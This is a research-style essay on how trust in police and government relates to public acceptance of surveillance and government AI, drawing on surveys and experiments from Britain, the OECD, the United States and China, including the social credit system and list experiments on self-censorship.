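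The experiment varied the details of a proposed surveillance law, but none of them substantially affected people's trust in the government or in other authorities, such as parliament and the police. Warnings about data security made people like the laws less without making them trust the authorities less. This is some evidence against the idea that disliking surveillance lowers trust, although reading one paragraph about a proposed law is a mild test compared with years of walking past cameras. Every version described a surveillance law, so the experiment can't show whether reading about one affects trust compared with reading about none.

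An experiment can change the description of a law more easily than it can change people's trust. Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, came close to changing trust by making people aware of how a government could misuse digital tools. Support for the tools fell in their experiments in Russia, Germany, Turkey, the United States and Estonia. Trust includes expecting good conduct, so this is the most direct sign that losing trust can lower acceptance. However, the tools were for government administration in general, and people may react differently to a camera that finds wanted criminals.

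Researchers can also test trust by varying who proposes a measure. *Security vs. civil liberties* describes a 2022 experiment in Germany that varied the threat from a terrorist attack, the ideology behind it, whether the surveillance targeted the respondent, and the party of the politicians responding. The terrorists' ideology played a minor role, but respondents' sympathy for the party proposing the measure mattered. This is consistent with the way American Republicans and Democrats have switched positions on federal surveillance.

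In the United States, however, Gunderson's *Facial Recognition & Sponsorship* found that support for an AI tool was about the same whether a local police chief or a private body backed it. Trust would produce a difference only if people trusted the two backers differently, and Americans may not. YouGov's 2026 survey found only a 7-point gap between trust in law enforcement agencies and trust in technology companies to use technology responsibly. If support rose with trust as it did in the Home Office survey, that gap would change support by about 2 points. Backing a tool is also different from running it, and people might care much more about who holds the pictures than about who backs the tool.

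Gunderson also found more support for facial recognition than for AI tools in general, particularly among white and Republican respondents. Public First found a similar pattern in London, where 33% supported police use of AI in general and 40% opposed it, but 60% or more supported almost every specific use, such as linking crimes or identifying repeat offenders.

Familiarity with a specific case may raise people's support for a technology even when they trust it less than a human officer. In *Artificial fairness?*, about 640 participants read about a police decision. The researchers varied whether an officer or an algorithm made it, whether it concerned a person or an area, and whether it turned out well. Participants found the officer's decisions more trustworthy, but those who read about the algorithm were 0.19 standard deviations more supportive of police algorithms than those who read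 about the officer. The outcome had no overall effect on support. A good outcome seemed to raise support when the algorithm had made the decision, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

These results make it hard to assume that trust affects acceptance in only one way. Trust might also raise acceptance by making people expect the technology to work, rather than by easing their fears. Trüdinger and Ziller (2022) argue that perceived effectiveness shapes support for surveillance. *Between security and convenience* cites a survey in six European countries in which people who trusted political institutions tended to think that surveillance technology improved their security. If privacy concern is the only mediator in a model, any effect through perceived effectiveness would be included in the direct link between trust and acceptance.

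*Trusting and controlling?* (Trüdinger and Steckermeier, 2017) examines information and political trust as influences on acceptance of surveillance policies in Germany. People who know the rules on watchlists can judge them, while people who don't may have only their opinion of the police to go on. Many Britons seem not to know the rules. In a survey for the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, 91% wanted all police forces to follow the same rules on facial recognition, but only 42% thought they did. When asked whether current regulation was appropriate, 38% gave a neutral answer. Support for checks was much firmer, with 81% wanting officers to review matches themselves.

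### Whether people expect the police to look for someone else

People may instead accept surveillance because they expect it to catch others. Those whom the police have never bothered have little reason to distrust them or fear their cameras. Trust and acceptance would then go together because both come from having little to fear from the police, and a campaign to raise trust would have little effect on people who expect an officer to stop them.

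People seem to expect that the cameras will sometimes scan them too. In the Home Office survey, more people accepted live facial recognition at airports than anywhere else, and they could expect to be scanned there themselves. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports that 54% of people would feel safer if the police used camera vans on their local high street, while 13% would feel less safe. Ziller and Helbling's null result for measures that affect all citizens also fits this interpretation.

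Most people, though, may expect to be scanned but not stopped. Ipsos found that 53% would accept less privacy in public if it helped the police catch more criminals, while 24% thought it more important to protect the privacy of "ordinary citizens". That wording separates criminals from ordinary citizens, and few respondents will have counted themselves as criminals. In *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology*, people largely agreed with using the technology to search for offenders and missing persons, but not to track citizens or to search for people whether or not they had committed a crime.

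People may prefer targeting suspects because they think it fairer to search for someone wanted on a warrant than for everyone, as contextual integrity would predict. The preference is therefore not necessarily selfish, and a better test of self-interest is to compare groups that differ in how likely they are to attract police attention.

The 2026 London poll suggests that opinions of police powers do not depend mainly on trust. The Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?* (2026) reports that white Londoners were only slightly more likely than ethnic minority Londoners to trust the Metropolitan Police (50% to 46%). Yet 39% of ethnic minority Londoners said the police have too much power and 32% said too little, while in London as a whole 32% said too much and 43% too little. The poll had perhaps 450 ethnic minority respondents, so the 7-point gap among them could be chance, but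 chance is a less likely explanation for their difference from the city as a whole.

Young Londoners fit the same pattern. In the past year, 21% of those under 35 had been victims of crime, compared with 5% of those over 65, so younger people have more reason to want protection. But people aged 18 to 24 opposed police use of AI in general by 52% to 27%, while the over-65s supported it more than any other age group. Younger people may expect to be stopped more often, although they also differ from older people in politics and in many other ways.

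In the Home Office survey, people from ethnic minorities were more likely than others to say that operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer chooses whom to photograph, is never acceptable. This use should worry anyone who expects to be chosen. But graduates were also more likely to reject it, and they presumably have no special reason to expect a stop, so fear of being stopped can't be the whole explanation.

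American evidence is mixed as well. Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* (2022) found that majorities across racial and ethnic groups favoured police use of facial recognition to monitor protests. That agreement would be hard to explain if people accepted surveillance only when they expected it to fall on others. Morning Consult (2025) found that support for facial recognition in general rose from 42% of voters in 2019 to 48% in August 2025, with the largest rises among Republicans, white voters, richer households and young people. The first three groups may feel relatively safe from police attention, but young people probably have less reason to.

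*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes an experiment, designed for a representative sample of Finns, that makes the harm to innocent people explicit. Respondents weigh security against privacy in a case where software screens air passengers, flagging between zero and four of them correctly and between one and 30 wrongly. A researcher could also vary who the wrongly flagged passengers are. If people tolerated more mistakes when the passengers were unlike themselves, that would be strong evidence that they accept surveillance of others.

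There is little evidence on what people who have been stopped by the police think of facial recognition, although their views would be the most informative on whether trust produces acceptance. The London researchers reported that bad encounters with officers seem to damage trust and legitimacy far more than good ones improve them. People who have had a bad encounter may reject the cameras because they no longer trust the police, or because they expect to be the subject of the next alert. Comparing people who trust the police equally but have different histories of being stopped would help to separate these two reasons.

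The imbalance between good and bad encounters also matters for how the police use the cameras. When officers act on a false match, they stop someone who did nothing to cause it, and a polite apology to the next person may not make up for that stop.

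## Government use of AI and trust in government across countries

People tend to trust the police more than their national government. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed 33 of its member countries, which are mostly rich democracies. On average, 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43% had little or none. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports significantly higher trust in the police, courts and civil service. Support for police cameras may therefore be a poor predictor of support for a ministry using AI on tax records or benefit claims. In the same survey, the OECD asked for the first time what people expect from government AI.

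### What people expect

The OECD also surveyed five candidates for membership. Most of the fieldwork took place between September and November, but two of the candidates, Brazil and Peru, took part earlier in the year and did not get the AI questions. The AI results therefore cover 36 countries.

National samples were large but not always random. New Zealand's had 2,004 people, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions*. Ireland's Central Statistics Office took 6,000 people from an opt-in online panel and matched them to a simulated random sample, according to its *Background Notes*. Differences of a few points between countries therefore mean little. The OECD average weights every country equally, so Iceland, with about 400,000 people, counts as much as South Korea, with more than 50 million.

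Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI "in the future" would achieve six outcomes. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts a score of 6 or more as confident.

| Outcome | Confident |
| --- | --- |
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
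| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information from unauthorised access or misuse | 32% |

None of the six outcomes had the confidence of a majority. The most common response was to be confident about none of them (35%), while 22% were confident about five or six. On each outcome, roughly a quarter chose the midpoint or didn't know, so a little over 40% actively doubted that agencies would protect personal information.

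People had more confidence in the practical benefits of government AI than in the safeguards, and the least confidence in privacy protection. Yet 52% thought that an agency would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, 20 points more than the share who expected agencies to protect it when using AI. AI may not explain the whole gap, because the question about AI also covers hacking, which people can fear even if they think officials are honest.

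### Services and surveillance in one question

The OECD survey can't separate views of AI that delivers services from views of AI that monitors or investigates people. The question referred to "government agencies" without naming any, so someone picturing a quicker passport renewal and someone picturing a facial recognition camera answered the same question. Just beforehand, respondents read a short explanation of AI that gave smart assistants and online recommendations as everyday examples, so most of them probably had something closer to a helpful website in mind than police surveillance.

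The list of outcomes was also mostly about services. It did not include catching criminals, the benefit that supporters of police facial recognition in England and Wales chose most often. So the survey can't show whether people would give up some privacy for more security, as the privacy calculus predicts.

Older people seem more doubtful than younger people about government AI in general, but more supportive of at least one use of it. Across the OECD, 41% of people aged 50 and over were confident about none of the six outcomes, compared with 24% of those under 30. In the Home Office survey, however, people aged 55 and over were more likely than younger people to support police facial recognition.

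The same agency often uses the same records to provide a service and to investigate the people who receive it, as benefits offices do. The Dutch government used an algorithm that disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background, and wrongly accused 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud.

The OECD interprets its results more optimistically, concluding that governments have partly concentrated their use of AI in areas of "relatively strong public acceptance". Of the 200 government uses it collected, 45 were in the design and delivery of public services, more than in any other area. But people can expect AI to improve a service without finding its use acceptable, and only 43% expected an improvement. Justice had the third most uses, and law enforcement, which the OECD grouped with disaster management, had the fourth most. The OECD acknowledges that AI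 typically meets more resistance in these areas, but its survey didn't ask about them.

An earlier OECD survey, from 2024, asked about a specific use of AI, helping to process applications for social programmes. 40% of respondents thought this was good for users, 25% thought it wasn't, and 30% were uncertain. In the same survey, 32% trusted the government with data collected through digital tools and AI, and 37% did not.

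### Trusting people and trusting countries

People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but high-trust countries are not necessarily more optimistic than others. Both can be true because countries also differ in other ways, such as their experience of digital services. Estonia is known for putting its public services online, yet more than 40% of Estonians were confident about none of the six outcomes. The same was true in Norway, Ireland and the UK, among others, while South Koreans and the Swiss were notably more positive.

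The OECD estimated how trust in government relates to the number of the six outcomes a person was confident about. It used a regression, a statistical model that compares people who differ in one respect but are alike in the others it includes. People who expected their government to regulate new technology appropriately were confident about 0.75 more outcomes than similar people who didn't. Those who thought agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes were confident about 0.25 more. Trust in the national government and civil service was also linked to confidence about more outcomes, but the difference was much smaller than for views on regulation. The OECD doesn't show the answers of trusting and distrusting people side by side.

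Trust may also affect people's beliefs about regulation and data, which the model counts separately, so its total influence could be larger than this result suggests. The strong result for regulation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regulation question gave AI as its example of a new technology and so overlapped with the question about government use of AI. People who tend to give high scores would also do so on both questions, which would make the link look stronger.

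The OECD suggests a "virtuous cycle" in which better governance makes people more confident about government AI, and that confidence raises trust in government. As with the London study of trust in the police, one survey can't establish whether the confidence or the trust comes first.

Trust doesn't explain the age gap either, because older people trust their national governments slightly more than younger people do. Unfamiliarity with AI may explain it better. About three in ten of those who felt able to explain AI to someone else were confident about five or six outcomes, compared with about one in ten of those who didn't know the term. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and people who overrate their understanding of AI may also tend to like it.

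Feeling at risk of discrimination also seems to lower confidence. Among people who felt they might face it, 40% were not confident about any of the outcomes, compared with 35% overall. They may expect an algorithm to discriminate against them as some officials already do.

### Trusting a government to regulate AI

Governments are supposed to restrain others when they regulate AI, but may need restraining themselves when they use it. A person could trust the government to stop a company from misusing data but not want it to search the same data, or the reverse. Pollsters have asked far more about regulation than about government use.

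Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI data, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States had the lowest share, at 31%, followed by Japan (32%), Hungary (33%) and Britain (39%). The highest shares were in Southeast Asia, with 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 73% in Malaysia.

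Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about their trust in their own country, the EU, the U.S. and China to regulate the use of AI. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers the results for people's own countries, and Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covers the others.

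| Who would regulate AI | Trust it to do so effectively | Don't trust it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Each of these figures is a median, the result in the 13th country when the 25 are ranked from least to most trusting. India and Greece count equally, so the median for the EU is not the share of the world's people who trust it. Trust also varied widely between countries. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 89% of Indians.

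Trust in foreign regulators seems to depend mostly on what people think of the country or bloc itself, presumably because few have studied its AI laws. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Poland, the equivalent figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% of those on the left.

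Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. Similarly, American Republicans and Democrats have changed their views of federal surveillance when the president changed.

The figures also depend heavily on the question. Pew found that 44% of Americans and 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI "effectively". In the same spring, Ipsos found that 31% and 65% trusted theirs to do so "responsibly". Effectiveness is mostly a matter of competence, while responsibility also suggests good intentions. But the wording may not be the main reason for the gap, because Pew also counted people with only "some" trust.

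The OECD asked how likely the government was to regulate new technologies, such as AI, appropriately. Countries rank in a different order on this question, and the percentages also differ.

| Country | OECD: likely to regulate new technology appropriately | Ipsos: trust the government to regulate AI responsibly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland | 60% | 55% |
| Mexico | 55% | 67% |
| Australia | 54% | 46% |
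| South Korea | 54% | 46% |
| Ireland | 30% | 49% |

On trust in AI regulation, Ireland is 24 points behind Australia in the OECD survey but 3 points ahead in the Ipsos survey. Chance can't explain the difference. Possible reasons are that the OECD asked about half a year later and treated the middle of its scale as neutral, and that both firms' panels may have been unusual. A ranking of countries by this kind of trust needs support from at least two surveys before it is used to draw conclusions about national culture.

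None of these surveys measured whether people trust a government to regulate its own use of AI, the question that matters most for surveillance. The ministry that wants the cameras often drafts the rules for them, as the Home Office is doing in Britain. People may expect a government to be stricter with technology companies than with itself.

### Which rules people choose

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* used a conjoint experiment to test what kind of AI regulation people prefer. In December 2025, the study recruited 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States. Each person chose between two invented proposals for regulating AI, shown side by side, whose features varied at random.

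Every proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, for a total of 256,302 proposals (14,239 people × 9 pairs × 2 proposals).

The researchers measured how much each feature mattered by calculating how often people chose the proposals that had it. People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 points. If nobody cared about the purpose, both figures would be 50%. Because the researchers assigned the purposes at random, the purpose itself must have caused the gap. People also preferred government authorities to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points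 each.

The researchers could study trust only by comparing people who already trusted an institution with people who didn't. Before the experiment, participants rated their agreement that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.3 on a seven-point scale. These ratings were not significantly related to trust in government or in technology companies.

People with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for having government authorities, rather than technology firms, write the rules. This preference was weaker among people with more confidence in technology companies, though even they slightly favoured government. The researchers made several comparisons that they hadn't planned in advance, which raises the chance that one result is a fluke, but the results are what common sense would predict.

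Distrust of government therefore doesn't seem to make people want less regulation of AI. The same is true of the Americans who wanted the government to do more to protect privacy, though few trusted it to make decisions about AI.

People preferred government authorities to technology firms for policing and warfare, but not for the workplace. The policing result is weak evidence that people trust the state to control its own surveillance, because the experiment did not offer a court, parliament or independent watchdog as an option. Anyone who wanted someone outside government to supervise the police could choose only a technology firm.

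### Britain's digital identity scheme

The public response to Britain's plan for a national digital ID gives some evidence of how people react when a government proposes a system that would include them, which surveys about government AI in general can't show. A digital ID is not itself AI, but giving everyone a single identifier makes it easier to link their records, and AI surveillance relies on linked records.

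Keir Starmer, then the UK prime minister, announced a digital ID scheme in September 2025, mainly to stop people working illegally. It was projected to cost £1.8 billion over three years. Nearly 3 million people signed a parliamentary petition against it, the second-largest on record, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). In January 2026 ministers dropped the plan to make the ID mandatory. They were still working on the scheme in June, when the Cabinet Office announced in *Business and civil society leaders brought together to help build digital ID* (2026) that outside advisers would help.

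On July 18, a spokesperson for Andy Burnham, the incoming UK prime minister, said Burnham would scrap the digital ID scheme, as Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026) reported. Burnham belongs to the same party as Starmer.

The petition is good evidence of strong feeling but not of majority opinion. Britain has about 55 million adults, so roughly one in 18 signed, and people who supported digital ID could not sign against the petition. Still, it drew far more people than the Home Office's consultation on facial recognition, which received 1,849 responses. Much of the difference must be because signing a petition is far quicker than answering a consultation. But a digital ID would also have affected nearly everyone, whereas many people may expect the police to use facial recognition cameras to look for someone else.

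Liberty's *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* (2026), published two days before Burnham's decision, reports a poll on the scheme in which three in four people were concerned that a cyber-attack could compromise their data. Nearly two-thirds were concerned about other parts of government using sensitive information such as health records, and about the same share were concerned about being unable to use a physical document such as a passport. More than six in ten were concerned that the government could track where and when people used the ID.

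Liberty opposed the scheme, and its announcement does not include the sample size or the pollster's name. The results are plausible but, like Opinium's on facial recognition, they measure worry about specific dangers, not opposition to the scheme.

### The idea, the government or the data

Britons may have rejected the idea of a national ID, the government that proposed it, or the way it would handle their data. History suggests they objected to the idea itself. AFP's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) describes Britain's long resistance to identity cards, and an earlier scheme from the 2000s was abolished in 2011. But if people objected mainly to compulsion, much of the opposition should have faded after the scheme became voluntary in January 2026. Liberty's poll can't show whether it did, because it measured concern only once.

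Some people may also have disliked the scheme because it was Starmer's, since he had become one of the most unpopular prime ministers in decades. That would match the German experiment in which sympathy for the party proposing a security measure affected how people viewed it.

Liberty's figures suggest that people worry about the data, but for different reasons. A cyber-attack would expose incompetence, while tracking people's movements would be deliberate. The worry about health records is closest to contextual integrity, because officials would see information that patients never expected them to see. The worry about passports is about people who can't or don't want to use a phone to deal with the state, which has little to do with privacy.

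The scheme's cancellation doesn't show which objection was strongest, because a new leader had good reason to drop an expensive and unpopular project in any case. Burnham's spokesperson said the time and resources would go to needs such as the cost of living, and the government planned to use the savings to cut tax on electricity bills.

A conjoint experiment could test whether people object to digital ID itself, to the government proposing it, or to how their data would be shared. Researchers could describe the scheme as compulsory or voluntary, name Starmer or a politician from another party as its sponsor, and either let departments share the data freely or require a judge's permission. With 2,400 respondents, each comparison would be between two groups of about 1,200, so a difference of more than about 4 percentage points would be unlikely to be chance. If people object to the idea itself,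 even a voluntary scheme with strict data rules and a popular sponsor should get little support. If they object to the government, changing the sponsor should affect support most, and if they object to the data sharing, requiring a judge's permission should.

But by now, many Britons would think of Starmer whichever name they read. Asking the same question before and after the announcement avoids that problem. If support fell suddenly among people who dislike Starmer but changed little among his supporters, that would suggest that the sponsor mattered more than the idea. If it fell in both groups, that would suggest that people had learned something about the scheme they didn't like, and pollsters could then ask what it was.

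Employers must still check that new workers have the right to work in Britain, AFP reported. If these checks cause little protest while plans for a national ID cause a great deal, people may object less to proving their identity than to a central system that records it. But the checks are also older and more familiar, so people may notice them less.

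## Facial recognition and social credit in China

People in China express more approval of facial recognition than people in Britain, the United States or Germany do. The Chinese government controls the news and punishes some of its critics, whereas British newspapers were free to report why nearly 3 million people signed a petition against digital ID. People in China may like facial recognition, may know little about its use for repression, or may think it unwise to complain in a survey.

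### Acceptance in four countries

The main comparison comes from Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, and her colleagues Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel. They surveyed 6,633 people online in August and September 2019. *Between security and convenience* reports the answers of the 6,099 who had heard of facial recognition.

| Answer | China | UK | US | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
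| Accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Neither accept nor oppose it | 25% | 28% | 28% | 31% |
| Oppose it | 9% | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| Accept government use | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |
| Accept it if the central government runs it | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| Accept it if private companies run it | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Support government surveillance in general | 52% | 47% | 38% | 40% |

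Chinese respondents were 17 points more accepting of facial recognition than British respondents, but the gap was 9 points for government use and 5 points for government surveillance in general. Much of the 67% acceptance rate in China therefore seems to reflect private uses, such as unlocking a phone, which 71% accepted. That rate is a poor measure of how many Chinese people accept police cameras.

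The researchers recruited people through more than 100 apps, offered small rewards such as vouchers, and set quotas for age, gender and region. People didn't know the topic when they agreed to take part, so strong views about cameras shouldn't have affected who joined. But the sample left out anyone who was offline or over 65, and people who answer surveys inside apps probably like technology more than most people do.

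Only 341 respondents came from western China. That region includes Xinjiang, where the authorities have used facial recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The people with the most to fear from the technology can therefore have had little effect on the Chinese average.

### Which hopes and fears went with acceptance

Kostka and her colleagues also asked what effects people expected facial recognition to have. They then estimated how each expectation related to acceptance among people of similar age, income, experience with the technology and other characteristics.

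| People who expected | China | UK | US | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More convenience | More accepting | More accepting | More accepting | No clear link |
| More efficiency | More accepting | More accepting | More accepting | More accepting |
| More security | More accepting | More accepting | More accepting | More accepting |
| Privacy violations | Less accepting | Less accepting | Less accepting | Less accepting |
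| Discrimination | Less accepting | Less accepting | Less accepting | Less accepting |
| More surveillance | Less accepting | No clear link | No clear link | More accepting |

The researchers expressed the strength of each link as an odds ratio. In Germany, the ratio between expecting more security and accepting the technology was 3.0. If half of the Germans who didn't expect more security accepted the technology (odds of 1 to 1), three-quarters of otherwise similar Germans who did expect it would accept it (3 to 1). The ratio was 2.3 in the United States and 2.0 in the UK. The article gives 1.0 for China, which would mean no link, but also describes the link as significant in all four countries, so one of these must be a mistake.

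Most of the table fits the privacy calculus, since people who expect benefits from the technology tend to accept it and those who expect harms tend to oppose it. As with trust in the police, though, one survey can't show whether the expectations or the attitudes came first. People who already like the technology may be more likely to select its benefits.

The last row, the most informative about China, shows that Chinese people who expected more surveillance were less accepting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they don't mind being watched. The German result is puzzling. The list didn't say whether surveillance was good or bad, so some Germans who ticked it may have been thinking of criminals being watched.

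### Social credit without a national score

Social credit systems reward and punish people and companies based on how trustworthy a local government or firm judges them to be. In 2014 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for a national system by 2020. By 2018, 43 cities were running pilots with differing rules, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on the Chinese economy.

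Most local social credit systems share records between agencies rather than monitor people in real time, and they make limited use of advanced algorithms. Officials put people on "redlists" for rewards or "blacklists" for penalties, which can include restricted access to trains, hotels, loans, good schools and government jobs. At least ten local governments have included rules for punishing petitioners and protesters in their systems.

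China has no single national score for every citizen, although many people in the West believe it does. The legal expert Jamie Horsley, quoted in World Politics Review's *Why China’s ‘Orwellian’ Social Credit Scheme Enjoys Domestic Support*, wrote that the authorities were not assigning one, "at least not yet", and SCCEI describes a system that still lacks a unified national framework. Some cities do score people, including Rongcheng in Shandong province, which has done so since 2014 and became the best-known example abroad. Lin and Milhaupt point out in *China’s Corporate Social Credit System* that the government has paid more attention to companies than to individuals.

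Technology firms run separate, voluntary systems. The most popular, Sesame Credit, belongs to Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. It works much like a loyalty scheme, offering cheaper loans and deposit-free bicycle hire to people with high scores.

Kostka surveyed 2,209 internet users about all these systems between February and April 2018. In *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, an article for the German think tank MERICS, she reports that 80% approved of them, with about half of the sample approving strongly. Another 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved.

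To most respondents, "social credit" probably meant an app with discounts. More than 80% used a commercial system, but only 7% said they were in one run by a local government. Of the 43% who lived somewhere with a government pilot, just 11% knew they were part of it. They made up about 4.7% of the sample, so roughly a third of the people who said they were in a government pilot seem to have lived where there wasn't one. As with the OECD's question about government AI, a single answer about approval covered both a convenient service and a means of control.

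### Telling students about repression

If people approve of social credit because they don't know about its repressive uses, telling them should reduce their approval. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested this in 2019 with 750 students at three elite universities in different parts of the country. They randomly assigned the students to four groups.

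One group received no extra information. Another read about the system keeping social order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. A third read about political repression, such as punishing a citizen who had criticised the government. The last group read about both.

The students' support for social credit averaged 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression lowered it by 12%, to about 6.6. Reading about social order didn't raise it, probably because the students had already heard that message many times. The researchers also examined 646 reports on social credit from the three main state media outlets and found that only about 18 (2.8%) were negative. Just one sentence in one of those negative reports mentioned possible political repression.

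Because students were assigned to groups at random, the information must have caused the fall in support, so part of that support depends on people not having the information. The effect was larger among students who got their news only from state media, which suggests that they learned something new from the text and weren't just reminded of what they already knew. But students choose their own news, so those who rely on state media may differ in other ways.

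Ignorance explains only part of the support, since students who had just read about a punished critic still rated the system well above the middle of the scale. Months of critical reporting might have a larger effect than one short text. The text may also have frightened some students out of criticising the system, since they had just read that it punishes criticism. Elite students are also an unusual group because they have good careers ahead of them and a lot to lose.

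The reaction to the information was not peculiarly Chinese, as Karpa and Rochlitz's experiments in Russia and in several democracies had similar results.

Support also depends on what the system monitors. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, showed 1,600 people in China either a Western or a Chinese account of social credit. The Western account lowered support only among people who had also read that the system monitors social rather than financial behaviour. Contextual integrity would predict this, because lenders everywhere check whether people repay their debts, but few people expect a lender or an official to keep a record of their private conduct.

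### Whether respondents hide their views

People may be afraid to answer any of these surveys honestly. According to the journal China Leadership Monitor, some may also treat a questionnaire as a test with a correct answer, since Chinese schools test students on Communist Party ideology.

A list experiment lets people express an opinion without revealing it to anyone. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. They show the first group four harmless statements and ask how many, but not which, each person agrees with. The second group sees the same four statements plus a sensitive fifth.

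Suppose the first group agrees with 2.40 statements on average and the second with 3.17. Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything except the list they saw, so the extra 0.77 must come from the fifth statement. An estimated 77% of people therefore agree with it, although nobody can tell which ones. If 90% agree when asked directly, about 13% of people are probably overstating their support.

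Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, used this method with 1,602 Chinese internet users in spring 2018. They asked one group how many of these they trusted: neighbours, classmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Other groups saw a fifth item, either the central government or their local government. Including drug users helped because few people trust them, and anyone who trusted every item on the list would reveal their answer.

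The researchers also ran a list experiment on the removal of presidential term limits, which had happened that March.

| View | Asked directly | List experiment | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 points |
| Trust local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 points |
| Support removing the term limit (excluding neutral answers) | 59.6% | 37% | 22.6 points |

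A majority still trusted the central government, but many people apparently said they supported ending term limits when they didn't. An estimated 44% of those who gave a neutral answer about term limits supported the change. Some neutral answers may therefore be a polite way to disagree, including those from the 19% who were neutral about social credit and the 25% who were neutral about facial recognition.

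These estimates are imprecise. The range of likely values for trust in local government extended below 50%, so the margin of error was at least 17 points and the 5.3-point difference could easily be chance. Results also vary between studies. Nicholson and Huang cite earlier list experiments in which respondents overstated their trust or confidence in the central government or national leaders by between 4 points (face-to-face interviews in 2012–13) and 28 points (an online survey).

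None of these experiments covered surveillance, but they give some idea of how much hidden opposition could change the results. If Chinese respondents overstated their acceptance of facial recognition by 4 points, the true figure would be 63%, still far above Britain's 50%. If they overstated it by 14 points, the true figure would be 53%, about level with Britain, and if they overstated it by 28 points, it would be 39%, about level with Germany. The same corrections would reduce approval of social credit from 80% to 76%, 66% or 52%.

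The smaller corrections seem more likely for facial recognition in general, because an opinion about unlocking phones is less risky to give than one about the country's leaders. Questions about government surveillance are more sensitive, yet only 52% of Chinese respondents said they supported it, compared with the 90% who said they trusted the central government. If most people had been giving the official answer, the two figures should have been closer.

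Fear could also distort comparisons between groups within China. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, found that wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents self-censored the most. Nicholson and Huang similarly found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in government, while those with low incomes did not. Wealthy city dwellers were also among the strongest supporters of social credit in Kostka's survey, but they may have overstated their support because they had more to lose by giving the wrong answer.

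That can't be the whole explanation. Older people were also keen on social credit, although they seem to censor themselves less than the young. High earners were more accepting of facial recognition in China, but also in Britain and the United States, where they had no comparable reason to be afraid.

### Why approval may be sincere

Kostka believes that her respondents meant what they said, and writes in Good Authority's *What do people in China think about ‘social credit’ monitoring?* (2019) that in-depth interviews confirmed the survey's results. The interviews are weak evidence, because someone who hides an opinion in an anonymous questionnaire is unlikely to tell an interviewer. The strong approval from half of the sample is better evidence, since a cautious person could have chosen "somewhat" instead.

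People also had practical reasons to approve. In the survey, 76% said that a general lack of trust in Chinese society was a problem.

*Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?* (Kostka, 2020) links this to repeated food scandals, pollution and a banking system that made it hard to get a loan. A system that exposes dishonest restaurants and lets people build a credit record could improve their lives, whatever else it does.

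SCCEI reports that people who trusted their fellow citizens less tended to support social credit more, because they believed it could make others behave honestly. Those people also need someone they trust to run it, and 59% of Kostka's respondents chose the central government, compared with 9% for local governments and under 2% for private companies. Estimated trust was also higher for the central government than for local government in the list experiments, so fear alone probably doesn't explain the preference.

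Surveillance by software may also bother people less than surveillance by neighbours or officials. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) describes an experiment with students in two regions of China and argues that digital surveillance offends less because no person intrudes on private life. Similarly, people in England and Wales were warier of an officer photographing them with a phone than of a live camera.

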